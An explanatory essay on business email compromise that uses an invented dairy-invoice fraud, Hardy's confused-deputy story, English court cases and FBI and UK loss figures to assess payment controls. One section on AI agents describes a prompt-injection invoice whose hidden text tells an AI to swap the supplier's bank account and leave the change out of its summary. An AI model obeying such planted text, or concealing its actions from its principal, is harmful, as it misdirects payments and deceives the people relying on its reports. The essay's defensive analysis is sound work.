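# Human employees as confused deputies: phishing, business email compromise, and what payment controls can teach about AI agents

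## How an outsider's email comes to move a company's money

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud by email in which a criminal poses as someone a company trusts, or takes over that person's mailbox, usually to obtain a payment. The criminal tricks an employee whose job is to make payments into sending the money, so there is no need to break into the company's bank account. Victims reported about $3 billion in BEC losses for 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

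In computer security, a confused deputy is a party that has legitimate authority and is led to use it by someone who lacks it. The term comes from a story about a computer program, but it may also describe a deceived employee, and it has become relevant to software agents that read a company's mail and act on it. Companies defend against business email compromise (BEC) largely with procedures, such as phone calls to suppliers, second approvals and deliberate delays. Some of these depend on a person doing the job, but others may work just as well when software does it.

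### One invoice, from order to loss

In this invented example, Tarn Valley Dairy needs 40,000 plastic bottles, and its buyer sends a $48,000 purchase order to a supplier, Osgood Plastics. A purchase order sets out the quantity, price and delivery date, and IBM's *What is procure to pay (P2P)?* describes it as a binding contract between buyer and supplier. The bottles arrive on March 3, and the warehouse counts them and records a receipt. The next day, Osgood emails an invoice requesting payment within thirty days.

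The invoice goes to a clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. The clerk compares the warehouse's receipt with the purchase order, and then both with the invoice, a routine that AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process* calls the three-way match. Some organizations apply it strictly. Florida International University, for example, doesn't pay a supplier until it has both a receipt and an invoice on file, even if the supplier has delivered everything (*Purchase Order Receiving and Payments Quick Guide*, 2023). The match catches bills for goods that nobody ordered or that never came, and bills at the wrong price, but it doesn't check where the money goes.

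The clerk relies for this on the supplier master record, which stores the name, contacts and bank account the dairy uses whenever it pays Osgood. Anyone who can edit this record can redirect payments, so the Washington State Auditor's Office's *Best practices for ACH electronic payments* (2023; ACH is the American network for batches of bank transfers) advises that employees who process invoices should not be able to change supplier records. The dairy follows this advice by having a purchasing assistant maintain the records.

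The fraud began in February, at the supplier. An Osgood account manager typed her email password into a fake login page, and a thief used it to enter her mailbox and set up a rule that forwarded her mail to an outside address. The U.S. Secret Service's *Understanding Business Email Compromise* describes the usual sequence: a stolen login, a period of surveillance, and then false payment instructions once the thief has found a suitable transaction. The surveillance can matter more than the break-in, and the Washington auditors' *How to prevent ACH and bank fraud* describes successful thieves as watching the correspondence until a good moment comes. By mid-March, this thief knew the order number, the sum, the due date and the name of the dairy's purchasing assistant.

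On March 17 the assistant receives an email with Osgood's logo and the account manager's name. The sender's address differs from the real one by a hyphen. The sender quotes the order number, says that Osgood's usual account is under audit and cannot receive payments, and asks the dairy to use a new account from now on. The assistant is careful, so she calls the telephone number the email gives for questions. Someone with a pleasant voice confirms the change, and she updates the record.

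Her call would have exposed the fraud had she dialed a different number, since a phone number in a thief's email reaches the thief. *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters*, from the same auditors, recommends checking every change by phone using contact details already on file, a practice known as callback verification.

On April 2 the clerk enters the payment, and the accounting system fills in the account number from the master record. The clerk cannot release the money alone, so the dairy's controller has to approve it. The controller opens the batch on the bank's website, sees "Osgood Plastics, $48,000", checks the amount against the invoice and the receipt, and releases the payment. The bank confirms that two people authorized by the dairy have given the instruction, and sends the money. The receiving account belongs to a money mule, someone who takes in stolen funds and passes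 them on, sometimes without realizing they are part of a fraud. The mule forwards the $48,000 abroad the next day. On April 20 the real account manager calls to ask about an overdue invoice.

The order, delivery, invoice, amount and debt in the dairy's file are all genuine, and only the bank account number is false. The accounting system still lists Osgood as paid, and, as the auditors' *Beware of employee fraud in the digital payment age* points out, only a check on who owns the receiving account can show whether the supplier got the money. The false number also stays in the master record, so the payment for Osgood's next invoice will go to the same account unless someone corrects the record.

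### Names for the parts of the fraud

The password was stolen through phishing, in this case a message that sent Osgood's account manager to the fake login page. The FBI's annual report defines phishing as unsolicited email, text messages or telephone calls that claim to come from a legitimate company and ask for personal or financial information or login credentials. Phishing often precedes BEC because it gives the attacker the access or background knowledge that makes a later request convincing.

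BEC is the broader scheme. At the dairy, it was the whole course of events, from the false bank details to the lost $48,000. The FBI's definition of the term has widened over time. *Business E-mail Compromise*, an FBI announcement with figures up to May 2016, described the targets as businesses that work with foreign suppliers or regularly send wire transfers. The bureau's report for 2025 also covers individuals and adds compromised phone numbers and virtual meeting applications to the means of attack, so "email" in the name is no longer quite accurate. Attackers do not always ask for money, either. The 2016 announcement described a then-new variant in which they asked human resources or bookkeeping staff for employees' tax forms.

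In supplier impersonation, the attacker poses as a vendor, usually to change the bank account that receives the vendor's payments, as in the email of March 17. The method exploits an existing relationship and a debt the victim really owes, and the thief learns from the real invoice how much to expect.

In executive impersonation, also called CEO fraud, the attacker poses as a senior manager and orders a payment. For example, late on a Friday, while the chief executive is on a plane, the dairy's controller might get an email in the chief executive's name ordering a $60,000 wire for a confidential acquisition before the banks close. There is no purchase order or delivery record to check the request against, and the attacker hopes that seniority and haste will lead the controller to skip the usual checks. In complaints that the FBI summarized in 2016, fraudulent emails had coincided with executives'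 travel dates, some contained the phrase "urgent wire transfer", and the sums resembled the victim's normal transactions. In a related version, the caller claims to be a lawyer handling a secret or urgent matter, sometimes at the end of the working day or week.

Mailbox takeover means the attacker logs in to a real person's email account and reads or sends mail from it. If the thief had written to the dairy from the account manager's own address, replying in the existing conversation about bottles, that would have been a takeover used for supplier impersonation, and the dairy would have had no stray hyphen to notice. A company can lose money this way even if nobody has broken into its own email. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies in the United States, reported on nine companies that had fallen for email frauds. JD Supra's *SEC Investigation Highlights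 BEC Risk and Need for Comprehensive Risk Assessments* notes that none of the nine cases involved a compromise of the victim's own email system. Some of the companies had received messages from imitation addresses, and others from the hacked accounts of their suppliers.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. In it, Hardy tells what he called a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed, set around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

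Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging output there to help find errors in the customer's code. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used, and stored them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write to STAT, the staff gave the compiler a permission of its own, the "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its home directory.

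SYSX also held BILL, the file with Tymshare's billing information. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked it to open the file for writing. The operating system found the compiler's license to write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

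The access check worked as designed. It tested only the permissions of the program making the request, not the customer's, and that program was allowed to write in the directory. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* give a simplified version in which ordinary users could not write to the billing file but the compiler could, and the system checked only the compiler's permissions.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. It could refuse BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and every new one would require another change to the compiler. The code was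 correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone later granted the compiler a license for an unrelated purpose.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the customer who ran it and Tymshare, through the license, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between the two, so that a request to open BILL on the customer's authority would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the patch did not generalize. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of typing its name, and a customer with no right to the billing file has no token for it. Hardy had a stake in this solution as senior architect at Key Logic, whose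 KeyKOS operating system relied on capabilities, but one can accept his diagnosis without accepting his solution.

Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog, quotes Hardy's summary of the capability approach: "don't separate designation from authority". Designation means naming the thing to act on, and authority means having permission to act on it. The two were separated at Tymshare, where the compiler applied its own permission to a name the customer had supplied.

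In the dairy's case, the thief likewise supplied the account number, and the dairy's staff supplied the authority to pay it. The bank correctly confirmed that authorized people had given the order. The comparison may not fully hold for people, who, unlike a compiler, can become suspicious and phone to check.

### When software reads the invoices

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A language-model agent is a language model that can also act through whatever tools its software provides, for example to send an email, edit a database record or make a payment. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for, as the dairy is the principal of its clerk. Suppose the dairy lets an agent read the supplier mailbox, update supplier records and prepare payments. The agent then holds some of the authority that the purchasing assistant and the clerk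 held, and it reads mail from anyone who writes to that mailbox.

Prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads to make the agent do something its principal did not ask for. An invoice might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white page, for any AI system processing the document to replace the account number on file and omit the change from its summary. A human clerk would be unlikely to see the instruction and would find it bizarre if they did. An agent receives it as text alongside the dairy's own instructions and may act on it.

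The email of March 17 was an ordinary business request with a false statement in it. It could mislead an agent as it misled the assistant, because the dairy does want its records updated when a supplier changes banks. An agent with access to payments is therefore vulnerable to false bank details as well as to hidden commands, which would not work on a person. A defense against one may not stop the other. A filter that looks for hidden commands would find none in the March email, but a telephone call to Osgood's number on file would expose the false account whether the thief had used a lie or a hidden command, provided that the agent could not skip the call.

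## Does the confused deputy description fit a deceived employee?

Calling the dairy's purchasing assistant a confused deputy is useful only if it helps the dairy choose its defenses. Hardy told a story and diagnosed the problem in it, but he didn't formally define the term. Two papers from 2026 each define it, and they disagree about whether a case like the assistant's fits.

### Four conditions, tested on the dairy

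Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the broader definition, as part of a mathematical model of how authority passes from one program to the next. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*), meaning permission to perform operation *o* on resource *r*, for example to write to a particular file. Priv(*X*) is the set of privileges that *X* holds. A confused deputy occurs when a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) meet four conditions:

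1. The user lacks the privilege: (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*).
2. The deputy holds it: (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*).
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, the deputy performs *o* on *r*.

Hardy's compiler meets all four. The customer had no right to write to the billing file, the compiler had that right, the customer supplied the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file as a result.

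The purchasing assistant's privilege was the ability to edit the bank account in Osgood's supplier record, which the thief lacked. The email of March 17 was the request, and she changed the account number because of it, so she fits the definition exactly.

The payment on April 2 fits less well. The thief never wrote to the clerk or the controller, so the third condition fails for both of them. The second is doubtful too, because the clerk could not pay without the controller's approval. It is more informative to call the assistant the thief's deputy and say that the thief's request then reached two colleagues through the supplier record, without their knowing anyone had made a request. The whole dairy could also be treated as the deputy, since the thief wrote to it and it paid, but that description obscures the point where somebody used authority for the wrong party.

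A larger difficulty is that the four conditions also describe honest business. Suppose Osgood really had changed banks and written to say so. Osgood cannot edit the dairy's records but the assistant can, so Osgood asks and she makes the change. All four conditions hold, yet nothing has gone wrong. Gallo's model can account for this, because a party's privileges may include operations it is entitled to cause as well as those it performs itself. On that reading, the real Osgood has the privilege of having its own bank details updated and the thief does not, so the first condition distinguishes the two cases. But the assistant can apply that condition only if she knows whether Osgood or the thief wrote the email.

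### The compiler knew who was asking

At Tymshare, authentication (establishing who someone is) worked, and nobody doubted which customer was running the compiler. Authorization (deciding what they may do) failed. At the dairy, both failed. The assistant thought she was dealing with somebody else, and the thief had no right to change the account.

Tymshare's first repair, which let the compiler open a file on the customer's authority alone, would not have helped the dairy. If the assistant had followed the same rule and made the change on Osgood's authority alone, the check would have passed, because Osgood is entitled to change its own bank details, and the money would still have gone to the mule.

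*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a confused deputy attack more narrowly. An attack qualifies only if the system has authenticated the requester and the requester lacks permission for what they request. In the paper's example, a logged-in employee asks a software agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers using its own permissions instead of the employee's. The dairy's assistant falls outside this definition because nobody had authenticated the thief.

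Siu and colleagues would put the March email closer to indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives in outside content. Their definition requires that the instruction come from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action not serve the task the user set. The email meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on what one knows. The assistant is supposed to keep suppliers' bank details up to date, not enter a thief's account number, but nobody can tell from the email's text which of these it is being asked to do.

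One of their examples has a similar problem. A cooking agent, told to order ingredients, reads on a recipe website that it should use the payment method ending in 9876. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation because only the user should choose how to pay, although they accept that the purchase serves the user's task. But in their formula for a secure action, any action that serves the task meets the condition on sources, so that condition would allow the website's instruction. A plausible payment detail from an outsider is also difficult for a purchasing assistant to handle.

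The broader definition is more useful for payment fraud because it focuses on the thief's use of someone else's authority. The narrower definition is a reminder that a defense built for Hardy's problem assumes the problem of identity has already been solved.

### A deputy who can refuse

The fourth condition, that the deputy acts because of the request, covers both a program that runs automatically and a person who has been persuaded, though the request causes the action in a different way in each case. The compiler could not notice that a file name was odd and ask the customer about it, whereas the assistant could have refused, waited or mentioned the email to a colleague, and she did make a telephone call.

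This gives the dairy a defense that Tymshare lacked, but it also lets the thief hurry or flatter the employee, which he could not do to a compiler. A person who believes a false story may even use their judgment to help the thief, as a couple did in a British court case. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt (2023) recounts that in February 2018 a caller told Dr Robin Philipp that he worked for the Financial Conduct Authority, a financial regulator, and was investigating fraud at firms where the doctor had savings. The caller convinced him and his wife Fiona that they had to move their money to "safe accounts". When a police officer visited to warn them, they would not cooperate with her. In March Mrs Philipp went to a branch of Barclays twice and ordered transfers of £400,000 and £300,000 to companies in the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her before each payment, and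 she confirmed both. After a tip from the police the bank froze her account, and the couple then invented an urgent contract to try to get a third payment released.

The Philipps were private customers, and Leggatt called the fraud a particularly egregious example of its type, so the case is weak evidence of how a typical accounts clerk behaves. But it shows that a deceived person who is asked "are you sure?" may sincerely answer yes.

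A language-model agent falls somewhere between the compiler and the clerk. It can decline a request or flag it as suspicious, which the compiler could not, and it can also be persuaded by text. Measuring how often each happens requires experiments.

### Bind the authority, or identify the requester

If Hardy's diagnosis is right, authority should be tied to the request, so that a deputy never uses its own powers to carry out an outsider's wish. Hardy's capabilities do this for a single step. Gallo argues that the protection can lapse when work passes through several programs, because each may have its own permissions and use them on a request that never carried them. He proposes that each step must show that it continues the previous step, and may carry only authority that the previous step had. If *C*ᵢ is the set of privileges carried at step *i*, then *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ, so no later step can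 use a privilege that was missing at the origin.

At the dairy, such a rule might have an email from outside start with only the authority to submit an invoice or ask a question. The assistant would still have the right to edit supplier records, but the software would not let her use it in response to that email. The false account number would never enter the record, however convincing the email was. Gallo contrasts this kind of protection, which works by construction, with protection that relies on vigilance at the moment of action.

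Gallo acknowledges that the guarantee has limits. He offers a model and leaves the cryptography to other work. The model also covers only how authority is passed along after a request begins, and assumes that someone has correctly established where the request came from. Suppliers do change banks, so the dairy has to give them some way to report it. A thief who impersonates Osgood through that channel starts with Osgood's authority, and every later step will then be valid.

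Someone who gives more weight to the differences from Hardy's story will want to identify the requester better. The dairy could call the phone number it already has, or check whether the sender's mail server is authorized to send for Osgood's domain. These checks address the false belief that caused the loss, but they can confirm the wrong identity, or confirm the right one without showing that the request is legitimate. If the thief had written from the account manager's real mailbox, the email would have passed a check on the mailbox. And if the account manager herself had dishonestly asked the dairy to pay her private account, the dairy could have identified her correctly and still lost the money.

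A company can reduce how often it needs to verify who sent a request by limiting which accounts can be paid. Most invoices require no change to a supplier's bank account. If staff and software can pay only accounts already on file, a forged email attached to an ordinary invoice cannot redirect the payment, and the company can reserve identity checks for the few requests that change the file.

Both remedies need information that is hard to get for a language-model agent. A company can ask the assistant why she changed the number, and she will remember the email. For an agent, Siu and colleagues say one would need to know which piece of text led to an action and where that text came from. They call perfect answers to these questions "oracle functions", which real systems can only approximate because the answers must be extracted from the workings of a neural network.

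### How English courts treat the same facts

Courts dealt with borrowed authority long before programmers did. In law, an agent is someone who can act for a principal and bind it, so the dairy's clerk and controller are its agents when they instruct the bank. Actual authority is what the principal and the agent have agreed. Apparent authority is what the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to believe the agent may do, and it can bind the principal even without actual authority. The outsider's reliance must be reasonable, and according to Leggatt, a party that fails to make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made cannot rely on apparent authority.

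The hard cases for banks began with dishonest insiders. Maan Al Sanea was the sole shareholder, chairman, president and treasurer of Singularis, a company registered in the Cayman Islands, and the only person who could sign for its account at Daiwa, a stockbroker and investment bank. He told Daiwa to send the company's money to other businesses he controlled, and Daiwa did. The company's liquidators later tried to recover about US$204 million, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd*. The trial judge found that any reasonable banker would have seen obvious signs of fraud, and that Daiwa had been negligent in paying without proper inquiry. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019), the bank had an implied contractual duty not to carry out an order it knew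 to be dishonest or ignore obvious dishonesty. The UK Supreme Court records that the trial judge cut the company's damages by 25% for the fault of Al Sanea and of directors who had done nothing.

Lawyers call this the Quincecare duty, after an earlier case in which a company's chairman diverted a bank loan. The judge in that case treated the chairman's order as valid, then weighed the bank's duty to obey it against its duty to take care. In *Philipp*, Leggatt kept the result but rejected that reasoning. On his account, no sane principal authorizes an agent to defraud it, so a dishonest agent has no actual authority. A bank with reasonable grounds for suspicion must therefore inquire, because the order may not be the customer's. *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), an article from the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, identifies this use of agency principles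 as the departure from the older case.

Mrs Philipp had given the order herself, for her own account, and had meant it. Her lawyers argued that an intention produced by a lie was not her real intention. Leggatt replied by quoting an earlier judgment: "Fraud does not negative intention." A bank that receives a clear instruction from its customer, or from an agent with apparent authority, must carry it out, and he held that Barclays had owed her no duty to refuse. Its contract allowed it to decline payments it reasonably connected with fraud, but did not require it to. He left it to Parliament and regulators to decide whether banks should share such losses.

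Tarn Valley's position would probably be the same if English law governed its account, though this is an inference, since Mrs Philipp was an individual acting for herself. The clerk and the controller were honest and believed they were paying a debt the dairy owed. Nothing about a $48,000 payment to "Osgood Plastics" would have made a reasonable banker doubt that the dairy wanted it made. If the clerk had been the thief's partner, the amount, the account number and the two approvals would have been identical, but she would have had no actual authority, and a bank with grounds for suspicion would have had to inquire. The bank's duty depends on whether the deputy is dishonest, which a confused deputy by definition is not.

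This matches Hardy's account of the operating system, which acted on a permission that was real. The law adds a point about identity. In *Moorwand*, fraudsters had set up a company in the name of John Stanfield, a real man who knew nothing about it, and had used his passport and bank statement to open accounts with a payment firm. A couple they deceived paid in £160,000, most of which the fraudsters spent within ten days. When the Court of Appeal heard the case in June 2026, both sides accepted that whoever gave the instructions had apparent authority unless something had put the firm on inquiry. Lord Justice Foxton (2026), in *Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors*, restored the trial judge's finding that nothing had, even though one of the firm's staff had written that a utility bill "looks fake". He added that, had the question been open, he would have seen no basis for disturbing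 the opposite finding. Courts therefore require reasonable reliance rather than certainty about who is asking, and judges can differ about what is reasonable on the same evidence.

Clyde & Co's *Apparent authority post Philipp v Barclays* (2024), a law firm's note, suggests that the test may extend beyond banks to any commercial dealings in which one side relies on the authority of the other's directors or employees. The dairy's assistant relied on somebody she took for Osgood's account manager, and her only inquiry was a call to a number that person had given her. In *Moorwand* the payment firm argued that its computers had made the transfers automatically, but no court had heard evidence on the point, and Foxton declined to say whether the duty applies, or applies in some modified form, when no person handles a payment.

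### Four questions to put to a payment control

The cases so far fail in different places, and each failure suggests a question that a company can use to test its defenses.

The assistant was wrong about who was asking. Calling back the number on file is meant to correct that mistake, as is checking the sending mail server.

Tymshare never checked whether the customer had any right to the billing file. At the dairy, a rule that no email can change a bank account would settle the question of permission in advance for every sender. Spending limits and lists of approved payees also limit what a request can achieve, whoever makes it.

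Whether a check is independent depends on what information the checker has, as well as on who the checker is. Mrs Philipp's bank asked her to confirm, but she was the one person who could not provide an independent check. In rejecting her claim, Leggatt observed that she already knew the size of the payments, their destination and that the companies were unfamiliar, so the bank had nothing to tell her. He suggested that if a bank has reliable information its customer lacks, such as a warning from the police, it may be right for the bank to alert the customer before paying.

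The principle came to computer security from older practice with locks and ledgers. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists "separation of privilege" among its design principles. A mechanism that needs two keys is safer than one that needs only one, because its owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organizations. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Because the paper includes deception, the principle covers honest people who are deceived as well as dishonest ones.

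Military computer security rules of the time dealt mainly with keeping secrets, but David Clark and David Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. They described two mechanisms from accounting. In a well-formed transaction, users can change data only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent. Separation of duty gives different parts of an operation to different people, which helps keep the books in agreement with the outside world. In their example, different people authorize a purchase order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize the payment, so an employee who wants to steal needs accomplices.

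Tarn Valley followed this advice closely and still lost the money. The four steps in Clark and Wilson's purchase example do not include changing the supplier's bank account, which is how the false number got in. The assistant entered it through the approved procedure, so the transaction was well formed. Separation of duty makes theft hard for insiders because they would have to collude, but an outsider who deceives one employee does not need the second to collude if the second relies on what the first recorded. The controller's only source for the account number was the record the assistant had changed, and how often two approvers fail together depends heavily on whether they share a source.

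*Can it be undone?* This question matters when things have gone wrong on the other three. Hardy's customer overwrote a file, which could in principle have been restored from a backup. Stolen money is harder to recover because it gets moved on. Leggatt allowed one part of Mrs Philipp's claim to continue, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the payments. She reported the fraud on March 27, 2018, and the bank didn't try to recall them until about two months later, without success. Leggatt thought the chance of recovering anything had been slim even on the first day. Tarn Valley's money had been abroad for more than two weeks before anybody at the dairy knew of the fraud.

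## What loss reports and surveys can and cannot show

If Tarn Valley Dairy reports the fraud to the FBI, the $48,000 loss becomes part of an annual total. An analyst at the bureau's complaint center may first assign the fraud a crime type and adjust the loss. These totals give a fair idea of how BEC ranks against other frauds. They are much less useful to a company choosing between a callback rule and a second approver, because they leave out failed attacks and the controls that victims had.

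### The FBI's count for 2025

The FBI recorded 24,768 BEC complaints for 2025, with losses of $3,046,598,558. Only investment fraud cost more, at $8.65 billion. BEC made up about 2.5% of all internet crime complaints and 15% of the $20.9 billion in losses. The mean loss per BEC complaint was about $123,000, compared with $20,699 across all complaints, but a few very large thefts can raise a mean far above the typical victim's loss.

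The means and shares in this table are calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Mean loss per complaint | Share of all reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 | 24% |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 | 17% |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | 15% |

BEC losses fell by 6% in 2024 and rose by 10% in 2025, which left them about 3% above their 2023 level. BEC's share of total losses shrank because other frauds, especially investment fraud, grew faster. BEC complaints rose by 16% in 2025, but complaints of all kinds rose by about 17%, from 859,000 in 2024 (CU Times, *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*, 2026) to just over a million. More crime or a greater willingness to report it could explain both increases.

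The breakdown by age suggests that much of the 2025 increase happened outside accounts departments. Complainants aged 60 and over reported BEC losses of $385 million in 2024 and $568 million in 2025, and the difference is about two-thirds of the whole increase. Some of them were reporting for a business and others had lost their own money. One was a property buyer in Missouri who received an email, apparently from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. Complainants don't have to give their age, so part of the rise in this group may only mean that more of them did. Still, the 10% overall rise may partly reflect fraud in house purchases rather than forged invoices.

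The 2025 report is also the first with a section on artificial intelligence, according to a law firm's summary, Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, mostly from investment fraud. Only 135 were BEC complaints, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of all BEC losses. The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it mentions AI. A clerk who receives a fluent email can't tell whether a language model wrote it, and a victim may also blame AI wrongly, so the 135 complaints show only how often victims suspected AI. The FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realize how far AI may be involved.

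### From a fraud to a line in the table

The FBI's figures include only reported incidents, and CyberScoop points out that an unknown number of victims never report. Some companies may not want their customers to find out. Others don't yet know they have been defrauded, as was the case with Tarn Valley, which believed for eighteen days in April that it had paid Osgood.

Each complaint gets only one crime type, even if the event fits several. If Osgood reports the phishing and the dairy reports the lost payment, one fraud may produce two complaints under different crime types. If only the dairy files a complaint, the phishing isn't counted.

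The FBI's count of phishing and spoofing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while the reported losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. The loss per complaint grew about eighteenfold in two years. Phishers may have become that much more successful, or analysts may now be filing under phishing some thefts they once would have filed elsewhere. The FBI warns that crime types and loss figures can change as an investigation proceeds, and it removes duplicate losses only as far as it can.

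The loss figures are also uncertain because the FBI doesn't state in its notes on the data whether money recovered through a wire recall still counts as a loss. In April 2025, for example, a city government office in Oregon reported a BEC loss of more than $6 million, and its bank then issued a recall for the wire.

### British losses, before and after refunds

British figures come from banks instead of victims. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the industry's trade body, covers authorized push payment fraud, in which the account holder is deceived into sending the money. Its "invoice and mandate" category, which roughly corresponds to supplier impersonation, cost victims £41.3 million in 2025. CEO fraud, which roughly corresponds to executive impersonation, cost £5.6 million. Invoice and mandate cases fell from 4,721 in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025, according to Today's Conveyancer,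 a news site for property lawyers. As in the American data, some of these victims are private people, such as home buyers who send a deposit to a thief posing as their solicitor.

The two categories total £46.9 million, or roughly $60 million. The FBI's BEC total is about fifty times as large, in a country with about five times as many people. The two sources count different things, so this gap doesn't show that British companies are ten times better at stopping fraud. UK Finance counts only payments that the account holder authorized and that a member bank confirmed as fraudulent. The FBI accepts complaints from more than 200 countries, and its definition of BEC includes transfers that criminals make after breaking into a computer.

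UK Finance also publishes a series on all types of authorized push payment fraud against business accounts. Between 2024 and 2025, business losses fell by 11%, from £84.9 million to £75.6 million, while cases rose by 13%, from 6,617 to 7,504. The rise in cases came from purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for goods that never arrive, and not from invoice fraud. Purchase scams rose by 914 cases, while all other types combined fell by 27.

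The size of the fall in business losses depends on how one treats refunds. UK Finance reports gross losses, which include money that victims later got back, and these fell by 11% from 2024 to 2025. Businesses got back £30.3 million for 2024 and £34.6 million for 2025. Net of those sums, their losses fell by 25%, from £54.6 million to £41.0 million. But the returned money includes refunds from the victims' own banks as well as money recovered from the receiving accounts. Since October 2024, new rules have required banks to refund many deceived customers, including the smallest businesses, so net losses can fall even if criminals steal just as much.

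A few large cases can also distort a national total. The accounting firm BDO's *FraudTrack 2026* (2026) puts reported fraud and economic crime in the UK at £5.5 billion for 2025. Money laundering accounts for £4.9 billion of that, and BDO attributes the surge largely to a few exceptionally large cases. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the value of fraudulent payments of all kinds rose by 27% to €179 million, although their number barely changed.

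### What company treasurers report

Surveys can cover things that loss reports omit, such as failed attempts and the controls a company uses. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), an American body for people who manage companies' money, runs one every year. For the latest edition, AFP (2026) collected 465 responses from treasury staff in January 2026. Truist, a bank that sells fraud protection to businesses, underwrote the survey, though AFP says its research department alone was responsible for the questions and conclusions. The survey found that 76% of organizations had experienced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2025. That figure counts each of these organizations equally, whether it deleted one fake email or lost millions.

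Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026), from the organization that governs the ACH network, says the share of organizations experiencing BEC rose from 63% in 2024 to 74%. The increase may be smaller, because AFP gives 74% in its key findings but 70% in its table of fraud sources, which covers only organizations that had experienced fraud. Georgia CEO's *Survey* (2025), a news report on the previous edition, describes the 63% as the share who named BEC as an avenue for fraud, so the 70% may be the more comparable figure. Even in a random sample of this size, the 70% would have a margin of error of about five points either way, and AFP's sample was not random because respondents chose to take part.

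Respondents also can't report frauds they never noticed. AFP found that 81% of organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion had been targeted, compared with 67% of smaller ones, and it credits the larger ones with better detection. They may attract more attacks, or they may notice more of them. Either way, comparing the two groups could make good detection look like a cause of fraud. AFP also says that 20 of every 100 attempts succeed, but a true success rate would have to include the attempts that email filters removed before anyone saw them.

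AFP asked which measures organizations use against BEC and how well they think each one works.

| Measure | Organizations using it | Rated "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to verify changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% |
| Training staff to recognize fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |
| Callback to a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
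| Ban on starting payments from email requests | 91% | 53% |
| Passcode known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |

Callbacks get the best ratings, and no respondent rated them below "somewhat effective". The ratings are useful evidence of what experienced practitioners believe, but weak evidence that callbacks work, because only about 28 of the 465 organizations lack a callback rule, too few for a reliable comparison. A treasurer whose company has lost nothing may also rate a control as effective when no thief has ever tested it.

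One respondent's company had a policy of verifying changes to bank details but avoided a loss only by luck. Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and accounts payable confirmed them by calling the number in the email, the same mistake Tarn Valley's assistant made. The accounting system then failed to update the details correctly, so the money went to the right account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire, which came back because the fraudulent account couldn't accept wires. In a survey, the company could truthfully report both the policy and no loss.

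### Why a change in losses can't identify the control that worked

The National CIO Review's *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025* takes the growth in losses as a sign that better defenses have not reduced the financial damage. UK Finance draws the opposite kind of conclusion in its foreword, where it says that record low losses from invoice scams and CEO fraud reflect the industry's investment and customer education. (Its own table lists CEO fraud only as the lowest since 2021, and the series starts in 2020.) Both claims may be true, but the totals can't establish either of them. Reported losses are the product of four quantities:

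reported losses = attempts × share that succeed × average loss × share of losses reported

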